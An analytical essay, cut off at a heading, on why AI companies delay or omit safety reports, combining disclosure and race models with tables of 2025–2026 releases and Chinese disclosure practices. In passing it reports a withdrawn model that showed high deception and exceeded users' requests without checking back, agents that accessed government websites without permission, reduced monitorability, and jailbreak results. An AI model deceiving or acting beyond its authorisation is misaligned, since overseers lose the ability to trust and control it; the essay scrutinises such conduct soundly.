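In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) tried to explain why managers withhold even information that would not affect their company's future earnings. One reason is that investors may not know whether a manager has the information. A company that never ran a test cannot easily prove that, so a company that ran the test and did badly can pass for one that never ran it.

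Let *p* be the chance that a company has no result. Readers who see silence then average over untested companies, whose expected quality is ordinary, and tested companies with something to hide. The untested ones make silence look better than it should. When quality is uniform between 0 and 1, Smith's general equation for this case works out to

T = √*p* / (1 + √*p*).

If a quarter of companies have not run the test, T is one third, so a third of the companies with results hide them and make up half of the silent group. Even if only one company in a hundred has not run the test, the 9% of tested companies with the worst results can stay silent.

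A company could easily remove readers' doubt about whether it ran a test by listing its tests and their dates, but not the scores. Readers would then know which results were missing and could assume the worst about them. They can already largely do this when a company's safety framework promises particular tests. If such a company leaves out a result, disclosure costs are a more likely reason than doubt about whether the test took place. Smith similarly suggests that disclosure costs better explain why listed companies withhold information that their managers clearly have.

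All these models share a weakness: they predict that almost no one will volunteer bad news. Smith cites research showing that managers of listed companies forecast bad results more often than the models can explain. In the models, managers care only about the short-term share price, whereas real managers may want a reputation for candour or fear lawsuits if they keep quiet. AI companies sometimes volunteer bad news too, as Anthropic did when it disclosed the file-reading incident with Mythos 5.1.

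### When danger is good news

In the models of silence, everyone agrees on which results are good, but people can disagree about the results of a dangerous-capability evaluation. If an AI model can break into well-defended software, a regulator sees a hazard, while a customer may see an excellent programmer. OpenAI used GPT-6 Astra's perfect hacking score to advertise the model. A race for records gives companies a reason to publish such results, and Anthropic's 2026 account of Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability may be an example.

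Research on listed companies helps explain which facts a company will want its rivals to see. According to Smith, this depends largely on whether good news for the company is also good news for its competitors. If a company reveals that its own technology has advanced, rivals may cut back, so the disclosure helps the company both with investors and in the product market. If it reveals high demand for something that anyone could sell, it encourages rivals to enter the market. A high hacking score shows the company's own progress, while a training recipe helps any competitor who reads it. By this reasoning, a company should publish scores and withhold recipes, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.

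Competition can also weaken the case for secrecy. Smith describes a 1990 model by Masako Darrough and Neal Stoughton in which a company hides good news to keep a newcomer out. When entry is cheap, the newcomer will probably enter the market anyway, so the company gains little from hiding the news and discloses it to please investors.

A company can advertise a model's capability by publishing its score without the test conditions. A company that boasts of a model's hacking skill also doesn't have the same reason to publish how often users get round its safeguards. But a high score may cross a threshold in the company's own safety framework and oblige it to add protections or delay the launch, while a low score can reassure regulators. Because a company can present either result favourably, readers can infer little from the result alone about why the company chose to publish it.

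### When knowing more makes a race riskier

Publishing information about capabilities may also affect how carefully companies behave. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so taking precautions makes a team less likely to win. The winner succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

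A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is low, the teams have similar abilities and cutting corners can easily decide the race.

Armstrong and colleagues derive the risk of disaster under three assumptions about what the teams know. Their formulas give these results for two teams:

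| What each team knows | Risk with *e* = 1 and μ = 2 | Risk with *e* = 0.5 and μ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, not even its own | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 78% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

With full knowledge, the leader can see exactly how cautious it can be without losing its lead. If Δ is the gap between the top two teams, the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, or full safety if the gap is at least *e*. In a close race, that level is nearly zero. Risk is lowest in both columns when teams have no information, but the second column shows that more knowledge doesn't always add risk. With low enmity, the runner-up is less willing to take risks to catch up, and a leader who can see this can be more careful.

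*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), a later model of races between states for a dangerous military technology, also finds that knowledge of rivals' capabilities can have opposite effects. States compete less when they discover a wide gap, but have reason to compete harder when they discover a narrow one. The paper also finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning. Leaderboards are somewhat similar, since a few points can decide who announces first place, although the prize is far smaller than a military advantage.

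These models describe a single winner-takes-all race, whereas companies break each other's records every few weeks, so the percentages should not be taken as forecasts. The concern also applies to only some of what companies publish. Rivals can learn how close the race is from benchmark scores and dangerous-capability results, but they learn much less about it from a description of safeguards or of who ran the tests. Armstrong and colleagues' result is therefore a better argument against record announcements than against safety reports.

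### Other reasons for silence

Trade secrecy is the hardest explanation to separate from the race, because both come from competition. A company that fears imitation, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, would fear it even if no one kept a leaderboard. Smith cites studies of similar secrecy in other industries, by listed companies that redact contracts they have to file and by managers who refuse to give amounts, places and dates on calls with investors. Trade secrecy is a good explanation for missing information about training data, training compute and perhaps details of test methods, but a poor one for a missing result on biological weapons, since a rival cannot use the score to build anything.

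Copyright suits give companies a separate reason to hide training data, because a list of sources could be used as evidence against them. In November 2022, programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI over the use of their code to train the programming assistant Copilot. Four months later, OpenAI launched GPT-4 without describing its dataset. The timing suggests that fear of lawsuits may have influenced that decision, but it would not explain why OpenAI also withheld the model's size.

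Security can justify leaving out hazardous details, and a company may reasonably be vague about a number that would show attackers which safeguard to try first. But security is not a very convincing reason to say nothing about whether it tested for such dangers.

Finally, a developer may lack the staff, computing power or expertise to run the tests. Some dangerous-capability evaluations need specialists in biology or computer security, whom a university group or a small start-up may not have. The race can also leave tests undone by drawing effort away from safety, as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. One can distinguish the two causes by checking what the same developer does when it has no record to announce, because a group without the means to run a test will skip it then too.

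### What each explanation predicts

If a company's safety documents are consistently thinner or later when it claims a record than when it doesn't, the race becomes a more plausible cause. The company's trade secrets, legal exposure and testing staff change slowly, while its position on a leaderboard can change in a day. Comparing different companies is less reliable, because leaders and followers differ in many ways at once.

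*Safety Not Guaranteed* analyzes races between great powers and finds that a laggard that is not very capable uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. If AI companies behave similarly, those close enough to take a record should feel the most pressure to rush, and those far behind should feel little.

The table applies each explanation to AI developers. Most of these predictions are inferences, since the economic models were not about system cards. More than one explanation may apply to the same release.

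| Explanation | Timing | Details most likely to be missing | Leaders or followers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort follows the score | Little to publish at launch or later | Thorough test methods and measured effects of safeguards | Companies that depend most on scores for customers or funding |
| Fear of losing the record | Report arrives days or weeks after launch | Whatever takes longest to finish, such as outside testing | The leader and its closest challengers |
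| Publishing costs more than it gains | Silence lasts as long as the cost does | Poor and middling results | Companies with weaker results, whatever their rank |
| Readers do not know whether a test took place | Silence lasts until evidence of the test appears | Poor results and the dates of tests | Mostly followers with no published testing policy |
| Danger advertises capability | Results appear at launch, prominently | Failures of safeguards, but not high capability scores | Mostly leaders |
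| Trade secrets | Permanent, with or without a record | Training data, training compute and technical methods | Mostly leaders with closed models |
| Copyright suits | Long-lasting, especially while cases are open | Training data | Companies rich enough to be worth suing |
| Security | Conclusions appear on time, but hazardous specifics never do | Working attacks and instructions for weapons | Mostly leaders, whose models are more capable |
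| Lack of means to test | Permanent, with or without a record | Most safety results, especially those that need specialists | Mostly small developers and followers |

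## What safety documents came with record-setting releases by US companies?

OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI (now called SpaceXAI) have announced many of the best-known benchmark records since early 2025. If companies publish safety documents late because they fear losing a record, the delay after launch should be longest for record-setting models.

The table lists some of the five companies' main releases, including many that had a safety document on launch day. The delay is the time between the first day customers could use the model and the publication of the first document with safety-test results. The column of gaps leaves out training compute and detailed descriptions of training data, which developers of closed models rarely publish, and lists only the largest other omissions.

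| Launch | Model | Claim at launch | Safety document | Delay | Largest gap at launch | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | OpenAI deep research | Highest score on Humanity's Last Exam | System card, February 25 | 23 days | All results except a risk rating | A card would follow |
| February 17, 2025 | xAI Grok 3 | First model above 1400 on Chatbot Arena | None by July 2025 | At least 4 months | All safety results | None |
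| February 24, 2025 | Anthropic Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Highest score on a set of programming tasks | System card, same day | None | – | – |
| March 25, 2025 | Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | First on Chatbot Arena | Six-page card, mid-April | About 3 weeks | All safety results | The release was experimental |
| April 5, 2025 | Meta Llama 4 Maverick | Best model of its class for text and images | Short card, same day | None | Scores from weapons-related tests | None |
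| April 14, 2025 | OpenAI GPT-4.1 | Record on questions about long videos | No card; some results in May | 30 days | All safety results | "Not a frontier model" |
| April 16, 2025 | OpenAI o3 | Records in programming and other fields | System card, same day | None | – | – |
| May 22, 2025 | Anthropic Claude Opus 4 | World's best coding model | System card of over 100 pages, same day | None | – | – |
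| July 9, 2025 | xAI Grok 4 | Most intelligent model in the world | Short card, August 20 | 42 days | All safety results | None |
| August 7, 2025 | OpenAI GPT-5 | Records in mathematics and programming | System card, same day | None | Most tests of the Pro version | The ordinary version is a good proxy |
| November 18, 2025 | Google Gemini 3 Pro | First on Arena | Card, same day; risk report, same month | None | Names of outside testers | None |
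| November 24, 2025 | Anthropic Claude Opus 4.5 | World's best model for coding | System card, same day | None | – | – |
| December 11, 2025 | OpenAI GPT-5.2 | Record on a test of office work | System card, same day | None | Tests of the Pro version | None specific to this model |
| March 5, 2026 | OpenAI GPT-5.4 Pro | Record on FrontierMath | Card for the Thinking version only | No card of its own | All tests of the Pro version | None specific to this model |
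| Early September 2026 | Anthropic Claude Fable 5.1 | Most advanced model for coding and office work | System card of over 200 pages, September | 10 days at most | – | – |
| Early September 2026 | OpenAI GPT-6 Astra | Most intelligent and best aligned model | System card of about 28,000 words, September | A few days at most | – | – |
| September 30, 2026 | Google Gemini 4 Argon | Google's next generation | Report of over 90 pages, October | A month at most | – | – |
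| November 9, 2026 | Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | Solved two open problems in physics | System card, November | Same month | – | – |

The clear failures all date from February to July 2025. Competition did not ease after that, so competition alone cannot explain why failures became rarer. Public criticism probably helped, and a California disclosure law in force since January 2026 may have helped too. Critics accuse OpenAI of breaking that law. Anthropic competed for the same records in 2025 and published its safety documents on launch day each time.

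### Late, thin and missing reports in 2025

OpenAI's deep research is a tool that searches the web for several minutes and writes a report. OpenAI advertised a score of 26.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), a comparison by the non-profit FAR.AI, noted that OpenAI had rated the underlying model a medium risk and promised a system card later. OpenAI published the card on February 25, when it extended the tool from its $200-a-month plan to cheaper ones. Since OpenAI could give a risk rating at launch, it had presumably run some of the tests already, but the first subscribers couldn't see the results.

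Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March, saying that it "leads common benchmarks by meaningful margins". *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) quotes a Google spokesperson who said on April 2 that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The spokesperson did not answer when asked whether the British or American government institutes had also tested it. Google separately described the launch as experimental and said it would publish a model card when the model became generally available, although anyone could already use the model.

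The card released in mid-April was six pages long. In Dataconomy's *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (2025), the AI policy researcher Peter Wildeford complained that the card gave too little information to check whether Google had kept its safety promises. Thomas Woodside, another critic, pointed out that Google had last reported dangerous-capability tests in June 2024, for a model announced that February. If Google had finished its tests before the launch, slow internal approval or a decision to wait seems a more likely cause of the three-week delay than the time needed to write six pages.

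Google then told Fortune that it would publish a fuller report "once per model family". By May 9, Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) said a technical report would follow once the 2.5 series was generally available. That report appeared in June, and its assessment under Google's safety framework found that the model's hacking skills had reached an early-warning level. According to Dataconomy, Google had also published no report for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model it announced in April. Flash was not competing for first place, so the lack of a report looks more like general practice at Google than the effect of one record.

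GPT-4.1, which OpenAI sold to software developers, held a record on questions about long videos, but OpenAI said the model was "not a frontier model" and needed no safety report. That description could still be correct, since the record was in a narrow class and OpenAI released the stronger o3 two days later with a full card. In May, OpenAI published some results for GPT-4.1 on a new web page, covering harmful content and attempts to get round the model's rules. The page had no dangerous-capability results for the model.

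Meta published a short card for Llama 4 on launch day. Fortune reported that it was similar in length and detail to Google's and that safety experts criticised it too. Meta wrote that experts had tested whether the model could help with chemical and biological weapons, but gave no scores. Meta was much more open about training, reporting 7.38 million hours of chip time for the two released models. Its closed rivals kept such figures secret.

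Meta also advertised a second-place score of 1417 on Chatbot Arena, but that score belonged to the customised version that drew Arena's complaint. Meta mentioned in the launch post that this version was experimental, but not prominently. The downloadable version came 32nd when Arena tested it. The public could run safety tests only on the downloadable version.

xAI released Grok 4 with no card at all. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to the company, wrote that xAI had run dangerous-capability tests, but he gave no results. In Nolan (2025), *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, the Anthropic researcher Samuel Marks called this "reckless" and asked whether xAI had run the tests properly and whether the results called for more safeguards. Marks works for a competitor, but outsiders could not answer his questions. Users had also found that Grok 4 sometimes searched for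 Musk's opinions before answering political questions. xAI confirmed this and changed the model's instructions.

xAI published a short card for Grok 4 on August 20, six weeks after launch. A month later, xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) came out with a cheaper model and covered misuse, worrying tendencies and dangerous skills. The comparison fits the idea that a record-setting launch delays the paperwork, but xAI had also faced strong criticism in between. And six weeks is too long for a company that just needed a few more days to finish a report.

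### Did rivals set the timetable?

Critics blamed competition for these failures at the time. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Nolan and Kahn that pressure to be first, best and dominant had grown, and Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology said that companies were releasing models too quickly. Both spoke on the record, but neither worked at the companies, and they were inferring the motive from the missing reports.

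The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to test its newest models, when they had once had months. Its sources, eight unnamed people familiar with the process, blamed pressure to release models quickly and keep ahead of rivals. One person who had tested GPT-4 recalled that testers found some dangerous abilities only after two months.

Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, answered on the record that automation had made testing faster and that the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The outside evaluator METR wrote in its report on o3, published a few days after the newspaper's article, that it had evaluated the model in a relatively short time and with only simple tools. Neither statement establishes that competition was the reason testing was quick.

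OpenAI published o3's system card on the day it released the model. A company can rush its tests and still publish on time, so the delays in the table would not show whether testing was rushed. The length of the testing period is also a safety-relevant detail, since it affects how much readers should trust a reassuring result.

In December 2025, two weeks after Google launched Gemini 3 Pro, several outlets reported on an internal memo in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declared a "code red". He told staff to focus on improving ChatGPT and postponed other projects, including advertising. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11, 23 days after Gemini 3 Pro. *The Verge* cited unnamed sources who said OpenAI had moved the launch forward from later in the month because of competition. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's products, said publicly that the model had been in development for many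 months and that the code red was not the reason for its release that week.

The memo is good evidence that a rival changed OpenAI's priorities. There is weaker evidence that the rival changed the launch date, and these reports contain no claim that OpenAI dropped a safety test or withheld a result because of the competition. Governments can also influence a launch. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners because the US government wanted time to assess the model's abilities. OpenAI released it to the public on July 9, 2026.

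### Records by versions without their own card

OpenAI sells some models in a Pro version for harder tasks. In tests by the research group Epoch AI in March 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro scored a record 50% on the first three tiers of FrontierMath and 38% on the hardest tier, according to *GPT-5.4 Is A Substantial Upgrade*. OpenAI published a system card for the ordinary version, GPT-5.4 Thinking, but not for Pro.

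In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (2026), Parv Mahajan and a colleague report that they mistakenly spent $6,000 running biology tests on the previous Pro model, GPT-5.2 Pro, instead of the ordinary version. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 78.3% on questions about scientific figures, about as high as Anthropic's later Claude Opus 4.6 with tools. They looked for OpenAI's own safety results to compare and found none. They estimate that the best model for biology research with possible military uses was on sale for about two months without published safety tests of its own.

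Readers then told Mahajan and a colleague that Pro is probably not a separate model. It seems to run the ordinary model several times on the same question and pick the best answer. In its GPT-5 system card, OpenAI had called the ordinary model's safety results strong proxies for Pro's, so it did not repeat most of the tests. Mahajan and the colleague corrected their post but still argued that the whole system needs testing because it is more capable than a single run.

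A simple calculation shows why repeated runs matter. If one attempt solves a task with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* independent attempts does is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If its attempts were independent, a model that succeeds 20% of the time would get at least one correct answer in eight attempts 83% of the time. Attempts by the same model are not really independent, so the true gain is smaller, and picking out the correct answer is harder than producing one. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, the ordinary GPT-5.4 matched Pro's score of 38% when it had ten tries at each problem and needed only one to be right. This supports the readers' explanation, but it also means that single-try safety tests can understate what Pro customers can do.

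OpenAI made an exception for GPT-5 and tested the Pro version on biology, because extra attempts can raise scores and the ordinary version was already close to the company's threshold for high risk. Google published a separate card for its comparable product. *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reports that the model had reached an early-warning level for help with chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI also priced Pro as if it were a different product. *OpenAI’s GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.4 Thinking challenge Google’s Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* lists GPT-5.4 Pro at $30 per million input tokens, twelve times the ordinary price.

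### Tests with and without safeguards

A model can look safe because it contains little information about weapons or because it refuses to provide that information. Bowen and colleagues argue that companies should therefore report two kinds of test. The first measures the model's dangerous skills before the company adds safeguards, since an attacker could use those skills if the safeguards failed. The second measures how well the finished product resists dangerous requests, including attempts to trick it.

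OpenAI reported results for o1 both with and without its safeguards. Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5, but didn't define the term or report how the finished models behaved. Google reported results for Gemini 1.5 only with its safeguards. Meta wrote that Llama 3.1 gave malicious users no meaningful extra help, but included little evidence for this.

Bowen and colleagues then tested four models themselves. They measured the models' chemistry knowledge with questions too harmless to trigger refusals, and rewrote those questions as requests someone building a chemical weapon might make.

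| Model | Correct on chemistry questions | Complied with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 70–75% | Under 15% |
| OpenAI GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Anthropic Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Under 15% |
| Google Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Under 15% |

o1 would look as dangerous as GPT-4o if judged only by its knowledge score, and as dangerous as Gemini if judged only by its refusals. The test was only a demonstration. Bowen and colleagues had no access to the models without safeguards, and they arbitrarily set the cut-offs for a worrying result at 60% knowledge and 20% compliance.

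OpenAI's later cards are clearer about which kind of test they contain. In *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, OpenAI estimates that 99.9534% of the model's outputs comply with its harassment policy, or all but about 47 in 100,000. OpenAI explains that this estimate excludes its other protections, so the real rate of violations should be lower. The tests of harmful content in *GPT-5.6* also leave out system-level safeguards. Readers still need to know how many of the remaining violations those safeguards catch. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI tested how well the model resists attempts to get hacking help that its rules forbid. Astra refused 91.5% of these requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

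### Why page counts mislead

The page counts in circulation for these documents (319 for Claude Fable 5, 77 for GPT-5.6 and 26 for Gemini 3) are not comparable. OpenAI publishes its GPT-5.6 card as a web page, so the count depends on how someone prints it. The Gemini 3 count omits some of the several documents Google published, which include the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). That report covers weapons, hacking, harmful manipulation and the automation of AI research, and includes an early attempt to assess misalignment.

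In *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) gathered 22 model and system cards totaling about 476,000 words, which would take around 32 hours to read at 250 words a minute. The full system cards averaged 30,700 words. OpenAI's longest card in the collection was for GPT-6 Astra, at about 28,000 words, according to *Model Cards*, an index of these documents by the same group, Free Systems. Anthropic's cards were the longest on average.

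Campsie and colleagues found that longer documents did not make models much easier to compare. Some cards focused mostly on capability scores, others on safety or behaviour. Companies often ran different tests, or the same test with different tools and settings. A long card can also report weak tests. A critic wrote in *GPT-5.5 The System Card* that OpenAI's tests of that model were "all pretty thin" and might well have missed new dangers.

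Page count is also a poor measure of how much a card discloses, because a company can add pages by describing the same few tests at length. A better check is to take one topic, such as outside testing, and see whether the card includes the testers' names, the access they had and their findings, which could all fit in ten pages.

### What came with Gemini 3.5 and Gemini 4

Google published safety documents for its Gemini 3.5 models, including the *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card*, which was online by May 22, 2026. The card reports that specialist testers from outside the development team examined the model, and that it met the launch requirements for child safety. It also warns that its results are not directly comparable with those in earlier cards because Google had improved the tests. The change may be justified, but it makes it harder to see whether the models are getting safer.

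For smaller models, Google relied partly on tests of other models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* cites the company's assessment of Gemini 3.1 Pro for the most serious risks. An August card for three speech products cites tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash, which Google DeepMind (2026) describes as its most generally capable models at the time. Google was applying results from stronger models to weaker ones, whereas OpenAI relied on tests of the ordinary version for the stronger Pro. Google's inference is safer, though not certain. Bankston warned in 2025 that a version adapted for coding or security work can behave quite differently from the model it is based on.

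The top model of the series, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was months behind schedule in the summer of 2026. The Decoder's *Google ships three new Gemini Flash models* attributes the delay to work on its coding performance. Google was behind its main rivals at the time but held the model back until it was better. A company that wants a record sometimes has a reason to wait, since a model that comes second doesn't set one.

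Google unveiled Gemini 4 Argon on September 30, at first to a small group of cybersecurity partners, according to *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026). *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), a post about the model's safety, followed on October 13. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), dated October, runs to more than 90 pages, while the first Gemini 2.5 Pro card had six. It has separate sections on outside testing for weapons, hacking and manipulation, and it reports tests of the safeguards separately from tests of dangerous skills, as Bowen and colleagues had recommended.

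In Google's report, the main assessment of hacking is about seven pages long and that of manipulation about fifteen, even though Google chose cybersecurity partners as the model's first users, so a section's length is a poor guide to how much the risk matters. Google found no significant overall speed-up of AI research from the model, but says that some parts of the work are becoming automated. This kind of finding is useful to publish because readers can check it against the next report.

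On October 28, *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced Google's "strongest model", with record-level skills in cybersecurity and long tasks. Argon's results would be an uncertain guide to its successor in those areas.

### Four companies in one week

Four of the five companies launched models in the first week of September 2026. The new models were Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Campsie and colleagues describe an open rivalry. An OpenAI executive wrote of moving into the era of artificial general intelligence, and a Meta executive greeted Muse Spark with "gemini who?". If competition reliably kept companies from publishing safety documents, some documents should have been conspicuously missing that week.

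All four companies published a card for their model, and Free Systems includes them in its index. OpenAI and Anthropic, which made the largest claims, published the longest cards. xAI, which had released Grok 4.6 in August, had also become more open, and Campsie and colleagues call its card the first extensive one for any Grok model. The week shows that companies can publish hundreds of pages of tests even when many models are released close together, though it is only one case and does not show how long each company tested its models.

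OpenAI reported that Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that people could less easily detect misbehaviour by watching its reasoning and actions. The company also announced new monitoring of all outside use in which the model operates tools, which requires significant computing power. Astra was the first model that OpenAI had rated as a critical cybersecurity risk, and the company delayed parts of its development for several weeks to strengthen the safeguards.

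### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to launch an improved model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but confirmed on September 28, after *The Wall Street Journal* broke the story, that it would not. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, quotes Saachi Jain, then OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what users asked without checking back with them.

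This is unusually strong evidence, because a named executive explained the decision and OpenAI gave up something valuable. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks without human help. The model's persistence made it better at finishing tasks but was apparently also part of the problem. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against unauthorised behaviour.

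OpenAI had other reasons to be careful that week. It had recently paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that some of its AI agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without permission. Its president was due at a White House meeting on AI the next day. A bad launch would have been especially damaging, so the decision does not show that OpenAI would give up a record without these pressures.

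OpenAI also kept competing by releasing cheaper models. It launched GPT-6 Sol and Luna on September 22, Anthropic released Sonnet 5.5 on September 28, and OpenAI followed with GPT-6.1 Sol the next day. Last Week in AI (2026) describes this as a race for smarter and cheaper models, with prices and safety measures among the main selling points. OpenAI said that GPT-6.1 Sol nearly matched GPT-6 Astra at a lower price, so it still had something new to sell while holding back its strongest model.

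## What do Chinese developers publish about the safety of their models?

By September 2026, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI were all publishing safety documents with their leading models. Chinese developers compete with them on the same leaderboards and often disclose much more about how they trained a model, but they rarely publish the results of safety tests.

### The SemiAnalysis count

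SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, tried to measure how rarely Chinese companies publish safety results for their models. It reviewed 857 models that nine companies released between 2021 and September 15, 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which relays a Reuters story from October. The companies were Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, which signed the Seoul commitments under its older name, Zhipu.ai. SemiAnalysis gave a company credit for a model only if the company had published a safety evaluation result that SemiAnalysis could match to that specific model.

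Only 31 releases (3.6%) met this standard, and only nine of those (1.1% of the total) had the result available at or before launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 releases. The other 13 presumably came with some safety information but no result for the model being released.

The biggest problem with the headline figure is that it counts every size and every dated update as a separate release. In April 2025, for example, Alibaba released Qwen3 in eight sizes, from 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters. A company that publishes test results for only the largest model in such a family gets credit for one release out of eight, even though it has tested the model most likely to be dangerous.

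Counting model families instead of individual releases could give a much higher rate. As a rough estimate, if the 857 releases belong to families of ten on average, and each of the 31 results comes from a different family, about 36% of the 86 or so families would have a published result, and about 10% would have one by launch day. Even under these assumptions, which favor the companies, most families would have no published result. The count also goes back to 2021, when hardly any developer published a system card, so the rate for recent flagship models is probably higher than 3.6%.

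Nobody appears to have counted American releases by the same rule. American companies also sell small models and dated updates without separate safety results, and OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1 or GPT-5.4 Pro, so an American figure would be well below 100%. It would very likely still be higher than the Chinese figure, but by an unknown amount. Chae and colleagues found that 75.2% of popular open-weight models have safety fields in their cards, but that figure isn't comparable because it includes cards with only a general warning.

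The SemiAnalysis figures are also weak evidence about the race. They do not separate record-setting releases from the rest. Most of the 857 models cannot have set a record, and their developers published nothing about the safety of nearly all of them. These companies therefore seem to publish nothing about safety as a normal practice, whether or not they have a record to announce.

### Tests that only officials see

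China Economic Review notes that the companies may have run tests privately. They often have to, because a company must register a public AI service with China's internet regulator. According to ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety*, the company submits a safety assessment of more than 100 pages, covering its sources of training data and its security measures. It also needs a list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords in 31 risk categories, including political sensitivity, violence and discrimination. The *Wall Street Journal* has reported that companies prepare by testing their models on 20,000 to 70,000 questions.

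Companies have made more than 6,000 of these filings. A Chinese developer may therefore have written a safety report of the same length as many American system cards but shown it only to officials.

Still, even for the officials who read them, the filings are a poor substitute for a system card. They concentrate on what a chatbot might say to the public, so a model could pass every question about politics and discrimination without anyone checking whether it can break into a computer network. They also cover services and algorithms rather than individual models. DeepSeek has only three registrations, far fewer than the number of models it has released, while Alibaba has 67.

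Chinese officials sometimes publish totals. In December 2026, the cybersecurity bureau of China's public security ministry reported on a year of police inspections of AI companies. *China's Police Found Training-Data Problems at Over 60% of the AI Firms* (Faisal, 2026) reports that more than 60% of the inspected companies had problems with how they sourced, labelled or used training data, and that more than 200 AI services had failed to implement required cybersecurity protections. The bureau did not name any company or say how many it had inspected, so customers cannot use the results to compare Chinese models, and companies with bad results do not lose reputation.

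### DeepSeek explains its training

DeepSeek became famous for publishing how it built cheap, powerful models. The table compares four of its publications.

| Publication | What DeepSeek disclosed about training | What it disclosed about safety |
|---|---|---|
| V3 report, December 2024 | Design, amount of text, chips, hours and cost | No tests of V3's own safety |
| R1 report, January 2025 | Each stage of training, including methods that failed | A remark about refusals |
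| R1 paper in *Nature*, September 2025 | More about the data, and a cost of $294,000 on top of V3's | Several sets of safety tests |
| V3.2 report, December 2025 | A new design for handling long texts, and the scale of later training | No documented tests |

The V3 report has enough detail for outsiders to work out the training compute, which is a safety-relevant detail that OpenAI and Anthropic keep secret. A common rule of thumb allows six operations for each active parameter and each token of training text. V3 has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the total is

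6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

DeepSeek also gave the number of chip-hours, 2.788 million, so readers can check one figure against the other. The report's only safety-related score comes from a test of how well V3 grades other models' answers.

The first R1 report mentioned safety training. R1 scored 63.7% on a set of factual questions in Chinese, below V3's 68%, and DeepSeek explained that safety training had made R1 refuse some of the questions. It wrote that R1 would have scored above 70% without that training. DeepSeek therefore reported how much safety training had lowered R1's score on a benchmark, but not how much safer it had made the model. One would expect this from a company whose readers compare benchmark scores.

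DeepSeek published the safety results almost eight months later, in a revised version of the paper in *Nature*. The journal's news staff reported that the team had added information about the model's safety and training data in response to reviewers. DeepSeek tested R1 on public safety benchmarks and on its own questions, in several languages and under attempts to trick the model. It rated R1's safety as moderate and similar to that of GPT-4o, and found that the filters around its online service improved safety considerably. It also admitted that a successful trick could get R1 to produce plans for making explosives, and that R1's reasoning ability could make such plans more workable.

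Those tests mostly measured which questions R1 would answer, not its dangerous capabilities. Still, *Nature*'s reviewers got more safety information from DeepSeek than its rivals or customers had. But less than three months later, DeepSeek released V3.2 without documenting any safety tests.

OpenAI did almost the reverse with GPT-4, publishing a long account of its safety tests and withholding the training method. Competition alone cannot explain this difference, which probably depends on whom each company wants to impress. DeepSeek gives its models away, so publishing a detailed training method adds to its reputation among engineers and hurts sales less than it would for a company that depends on selling access. Engineers who download a model also have little reason to ask for a biological-weapons test.

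### Tencent and Hy4

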